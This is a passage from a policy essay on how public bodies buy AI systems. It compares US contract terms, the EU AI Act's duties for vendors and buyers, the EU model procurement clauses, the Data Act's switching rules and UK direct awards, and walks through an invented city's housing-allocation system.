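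The argument is sound but incomplete. An agency that holds a copy of the weights can move from one hosting company to another and take its adjusted model along. The publisher can't withdraw the copy, raise its price or change it overnight. The agency can also rerun a two-year-old decision on the model version that made it, which a vendor of closed models may refuse to allow. M-25-22 already mentions open-source licences as something agencies can look for when comparing offers. But if Nvidia reads GSA's flowdown duties correctly, they would push agencies towards closed models.

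Downloading a model doesn't remove every kind of dependence. Most agencies would still pay a company to run it, connect it to their records and choose its settings, and they could become locked in to that company instead. Michigan's agency wrote its own fraud rules and still took years to replace the system. Downloaded models also become outdated, and an agency that wants newer abilities will depend on somebody to release them. Open weights help most when the agency has a few people who can install and test a model themselves.

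When an agency downloads an open model, someone also has to check it for security flaws. White House officials said in August that the government would review closed models for such risks but not open ones, though this could change. The companies' letter points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is a good reason to inspect closed models, but it doesn't justify leaving agencies to check open ones on their own.

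### Who gains from each term

Suppose a federal agency buys a general-purpose model to help decide disability claims, and the vendor's usage policy forbids denying a benefit without human review. An "any lawful use" term like the Pentagon's would override that ban. The agency could then deny claims without human review where the law allows it, and the vendor would have no say. Claimants would lose a safeguard, although a weak one, since the vendor might never learn that the agency had ignored the ban.

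| Contract term or rule | What the buyer gains | What the person affected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Portable data and models | It can leave a bad vendor | Nothing directly |
| Tests on data the vendor can't see | It can find errors | Fewer errors, if the agency acts on the results |
| No training on agency data | Control of its records | Some privacy |
| Any lawful use | Freedom from the vendor's limits | Nothing, and perhaps the loss of a safeguard |
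| Neutrality | A ground for rejecting a model | Little, unless someone independent judges neutrality |
| Human oversight and appeal | A duty it may find inconvenient | A chance to correct the decision |

The first three terms return power to the buyer by giving it information or a way to leave the vendor. A neutrality term could do the same if it set a measurable standard, such as similar error rates for different groups of claimants. If officials alone judge whether a model is neutral, the term mostly lets the executive put pressure on vendors, and claimants have no say. The "any lawful use" term lets the executive, rather than the vendor, decide how a model may be used, and the executive's lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful.

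Only the last row includes a right for the person affected, and they can use it only if they know that a decision was made about them. A disability claimant gets a letter, but someone the military watches or targets gets no notice and has nowhere to appeal, so the checks on those decisions have to come from outside the contract. Congress could require the Defense Department to keep a record of what its software showed the officer who approved a strike, and to give that record to an independent inquiry when civilians die.

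## European law and model contract clauses

US agencies get most of their protection against vendors by negotiating for it. The European Union has written some of the same protection into law in the AI Act of 2024, which imposes separate duties on the company that builds a high-risk system and the body that uses it. The vendor owes its duties to every customer, so a small town doesn't have to bargain for them. But the Act does not specify who chooses a threshold, and it gives buyers little right to examine what they have bought. The EU also offers public buyers free model contract clauses that address some of these gaps, if the vendor agrees to them.

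### Which systems the Act covers

In an ordinary purchase, the vendor is what the Act calls the "provider" and the buyer is the "deployer". Most of their duties apply only to high-risk systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and judging who qualifies for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, give ranking applicants for social housing as one example.

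Under the draft, a system stays high-risk even if a person checks every output, because the classification depends on what the system is for. In New York, the audit duty depends instead on how the employer uses the output. The draft also classifies software that only flags applications for a fraud check as high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a benefit before any official has looked at the claim.

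A vendor can claim an exemption from the high-risk duties for a supporting tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. One of the draft's examples is software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits. The exemption is based on the assumption that the official also reviews the reports. If the official has time to read only the summary, a missing line can decide the case even though the software is exempt.

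Software that follows fixed rules may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, or a housing list that adds up points from a table the council adopted. A published points table is easier to contest than a trained model, but written rules can still cause harm, as they did in MiDAS.

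### What the vendor owes

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, includes the changes that took effect in July 2026. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked. The Act specifies what these logs must contain, at a minimum, only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result. A housing system could probably comply with a log that records neither the threshold nor the person who chose it.

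Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to deliver the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This rules out software that nobody can overrule, but would not clearly rule out an arrangement like Medicare's WISeR pilot. A company that runs its own system on an agency's behalf would probably be both provider and deployer, so the people able to override the software would be its own staff.

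The vendor must also write instructions for use and technical documentation. The instructions go to the buyer and give the system's accuracy, its known risks and guidance on interpreting its output. The technical documentation is fuller and is for regulators, and the Act does not require the vendor to show it to an ordinary buyer.

### What the buyer owes

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the buyer to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The buyer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

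The buyer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum time and does not address penalties for reviewers who disagree with the software. It therefore leaves two of the conditions for meaningful review to the buyer's discretion.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then send the results to a regulator. A council could use this assessment to check whether the threshold is right, although Article 27 doesn't mention thresholds. In similar cases the buyer can rely on an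 assessment the vendor has already done. This saves work, but a vendor's general assessment won't cover local facts, such as a city having only two caseworkers.

### When a buyer takes on the builder's duties

Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its current wording, a buyer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
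- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A city could do the first almost by accident if it put its logo on the vendor's housing tool. It could do the third by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

The original vendor must then help, which under the 2026 amendments includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing. The amendments also let regulators fine a vendor that refuses. But the vendor doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a chatbot company can put that statement in its standard terms. This is fair to a company that never offered its product for housing, but a city that ignores the statement would have all the builder's duties and no right to the information it needs to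 meet them.

Article 25 also requires a vendor to have a written agreement with its component suppliers specifying the information and access they will provide. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. So the EU places some duties on publishers of downloadable models, a policy Nvidia opposes in the United States.

### The right to an explanation, and the new dates

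*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and seriously affect them. The buyer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so the right still applies when a caseworker signs off on the decision.

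Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. That is plausible for fully automated refusals but less convincing where a person makes the final decision, because the German credit cases showed how hard it can be to bring such decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

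Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It cites late technical standards and member states' slow progress in setting up the bodies that check compliance.

A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a housing system in spring 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore run it for three years without being subject to these duties.

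It is unclear whether anyone could use Article 86 before December 2027. The postponement does not name the article, which is in a different chapter, but the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

### The model clauses

A contract can impose similar duties immediately. A community of public buyers supported by the Commission published updated model clauses on 5 March 2025, following a first version in 2023 (Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). There are two voluntary templates, one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect the Commission's official position. Buyers attach the clauses to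 a main contract and can also apply them to software that the AI Act doesn't cover, such as a program that follows fixed rules.

Article 4 of the clauses requires the vendor to hand over technical documentation detailed enough for the buyer or a third party to check the system. The documentation must cover the main design choices, what the system optimises for, the trade-offs the vendor made, and any pre-trained model from another company. This goes well beyond the Act, which reserves such material for regulators. These topics are also close to what Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to think about before they buy.

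Article 20 lets the buyer audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification. The vendor must answer questions, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer may publish the conclusions and set a deadline for fixing defects. The buyer also chooses and pays the auditor, which avoids the conflict of interest in New York's audits. It normally pays the vendor's reasonable costs too, but not if the audit finds a breach. However, the audit tests whether the vendor has kept to the clauses, so if the buyer left the annex on accuracy blank, the auditor has no figure to hold the vendor to.

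Article 14, on explanations, is the most useful clause for the people affected, but it is optional. It obliges the vendor to help the buyer explain individual decisions and to supply the technical information needed to show how the system produced a particular output. The buyer may pass this information on to the person concerned. A further option extends the duty to source code, training data and model parameters. Most vendors would presumably resist this extension, but a buyer could drop it and still get the kind of explanation that the European court required in the Austrian credit case.

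Under Articles 15 to 17, the buyer owns the data it provides and any data created under the contract, including labels and corrections that its staff add. The vendor may use this data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more, and must destroy it if asked. On request, the vendor must hand over the latest version of the data in a common file format that the buyer chooses. It must also hand over its own training data unless the parties agree otherwise.

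The vendor keeps the logs during the contract and delivers them at the end under article 5, but the buyer has to select another option to get real-time access. None of these articles transfers the trained model, so a buyer that wants to keep it needs a term for that in the main contract.

There is little evidence of how many public bodies use the clauses. The European Commission's *Procurement of AI* page offers them in every EU language and invites public organisations to pilot them and report back, which suggests that experience was still limited when the page was written. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion piece on the website of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as fast becoming a standard for private contracts, but this is one practitioner's impression and concerns companies rather than public bodies.

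### What the Data Act lets a buyer take away

A separate law, the EU Data Act, has applied since September 2025 and makes it easier to leave a cloud service, including software that customers use over the internet. The contract may not require more than two months' notice. The vendor must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 the vendor may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from that date it may not charge for the switch.

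These rules remove some of the easiest ways to lock in a customer, such as charging a fee for every gigabyte of data transferred out. They don't ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and some of the rules don't apply to a service built mainly for one customer.

Under the Act, the customer can take the data it put in, the outputs, and related records, but not material protected by the vendor's intellectual property or trade secrets. That exclusion will often cover a model the vendor has tuned on a city's cases. The city then leaves with the cases and scores, but without the model weights used to compute the scores. A new vendor can train another model on the same cases, but that model may not rank people in the same order.

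Staff skills don't fully transfer to a new system either. A caseworker who has used a system for three years may know that it underrates people with irregular earnings and correct for that without thinking. She will have to learn the next system's weaknesses, probably by making mistakes. The Data Act can shorten the formal notice period, but the city still needs time to run the old and new systems side by side.

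### A city buys a housing system

An invented city has 6,000 households on its housing waiting list and about 400 flats to allocate each year. It buys a system that scores each household's urgency from 0 to 100. Caseworkers open the files of the roughly 500 households that score 70 or more, a threshold the vendor chose. One mother scores 66 and gets a letter saying she doesn't have priority. The software did not read the doctor's note in her file about her son's asthma.

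The table assumes that the Act's high-risk duties have started to apply.

| Question | AI Act | Model clauses | What the city should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | No article assigns the choice | Article 4 makes the vendor document its design choices | A term giving the choice to the council, with each change logged |
| Who may inspect the system? | Regulators | The city or its auditor, under articles 4 and 20 | A right to run its own test cases |
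| Who explains a refusal? | The city, under Article 86 | The vendor must help, if the city selected article 14 | A deadline for the vendor's answer |
| What happens when the contract ends? | Logs last at least six months | The city gets data and logs, under articles 5 and 17 | A right to keep using the old model for a time |

The threshold is the biggest gap. At 60, caseworkers would open 1,200 files instead of 500. At half an hour each, the extra 700 files would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks of one caseworker's time. A council could reasonably choose either threshold, but it should make that choice knowingly. The Act might even discourage the city from changing the threshold, because buyers must follow the vendor's instructions. A change that the vendor did not foresee could also count as a substantial modification, which would make the city the provider. Before signing, the city should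 therefore have the vendor list the permitted range of thresholds in the instructions.

When the mother asks for an explanation, the city can tell her that she scored 66, that the threshold was 70 and that nobody opened her file. It may not know whether the doctor's note would have mattered unless the contract includes article 14 of the clauses, under which the vendor can enter the child's illness, rerun the case and report a score of 78. That would give her a strong argument for an appeal, but the right to appeal has to come from national law because Article 86 provides only an explanation. She probably wouldn't have to wait for Article 86 to apply, since a score that keeps a file closed may already count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

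If the city refused her in January and a tribunal hears her appeal in September, a log kept for only the six-month minimum may already be gone. Article 5 of the clauses requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then give them to the city.

Suppose the city changes vendors after four years. The new system also gives priority to 500 households, but only 430 of those had it under the old system. The other 70 households on the old list lose priority although their circumstances haven't changed. If the city runs both systems in parallel for a few months, caseworkers can read those 70 files, and the 70 that replaced them, before the city sends any letters.

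### Britain: responsible buyers and direct awards

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its courts and regulators hold the buyer responsible. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition software, partly because the force had not checked it for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, whose legal duty to consider equality was "non-delegable". Under the Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance, a public body keeps this duty even when an outside company builds or runs the system.

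Like the Houston ruling, this rightly places the responsibility on the buyer. But a buyer can meet it only if the vendor provides the necessary information, and the best time to insist on that is while several vendors are competing for the contract.

British public bodies often skip that stage. They have signed more than 280 AI deals without competition since Labour took office in July 2024, and another 42 with limited competition, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). The deals were worth more than £500 million in total. The campaign group used data from Sell to State, a company that tracks public contracts.

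Most of this was legal, because the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the dataset. The threshold for competition starts at £207,720 for bodies such as local councils and rises to more than £5 million for some defence work. As in the American cities, the thresholds are based on the contract's price.

The figures are only a rough guide to the problem. They leave out long-term agreements with pre-approved companies, and contracts whose descriptions contain no AI keyword, including a £240 million Ministry of Defence deal with Palantir. They include some contracts that give vendors no power over decisions. The largest contract in the dataset, for example, pays two consultancies to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management. The number of deals that involve a system for judging people is unknown. A direct award doesn't prove that the buyer accepted bad terms, but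 it does mean that no rival offered better ones.

### Costs, paperwork and bargaining power

Compliance costs tend to favour large vendors because many of these costs are fixed. If documentation, logging and quality checks for a housing system cost €200,000, a vendor with 100 customers needs €2,000 from each to cover them, while one with four customers needs €50,000. The model clauses add to small vendors' disadvantage by allowing no extra fee for most of the work they require, so a small vendor must raise its price or not bid. Buyers could then have fewer vendors to choose from, even though the rules are meant to protect them from dependence.

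The 2026 amendments reduce the burden somewhat. Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, may use a simplified documentation form and face lower maximum fines. A buyer can also demand less when less is at stake, which is the purpose of the lighter template. But simpler forms don't make proper testing cheaper, and the buyer should be reluctant to give up that testing.

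Vendors and public bodies can also meet their duties only on paper. A vendor can deliver an override button, and a city can name a trained overseer and submit its rights assessment, but the overseer may still approve every ranking without reading a case file. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that oversight may be "technically present but practically unusable", for example because of a poor interface or time pressure. They argue that if a buyer does not specify how staff will work with the system, the vendor's design choices will determine this, and the system's output may decide cases in practice.

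The paper proposes turning each principle into a requirement that somebody can test before the buyer accepts the system. A city could require staff to work through realistic cases, and withhold payment until the staff can override a recommendation and find both the recommendation and the final decision in the log. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of it. The test would work better if the cases included planted errors.

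Unequal bargaining power is harder to fix. Without negotiating, a buyer mostly gets instructions and an override function from the Act. The rights it would need to check the vendor's work, such as technical documentation, audits and help with explanations, come from voluntary clauses. A town of 20,000 people is unlikely to persuade a global software company to accept site visits, so the weakest buyers will often go without them.

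A small buyer has the most leverage before it chooses a vendor. Abbasi and colleagues point out that a buyer can make such terms a condition of bidding or award points for them when it compares offers. A British council spending £150,000 on a housing system doesn't have to hold a formal tender, but it could still ask three vendors for quotes and buy from one that accepts audits and agrees to explain refusals.
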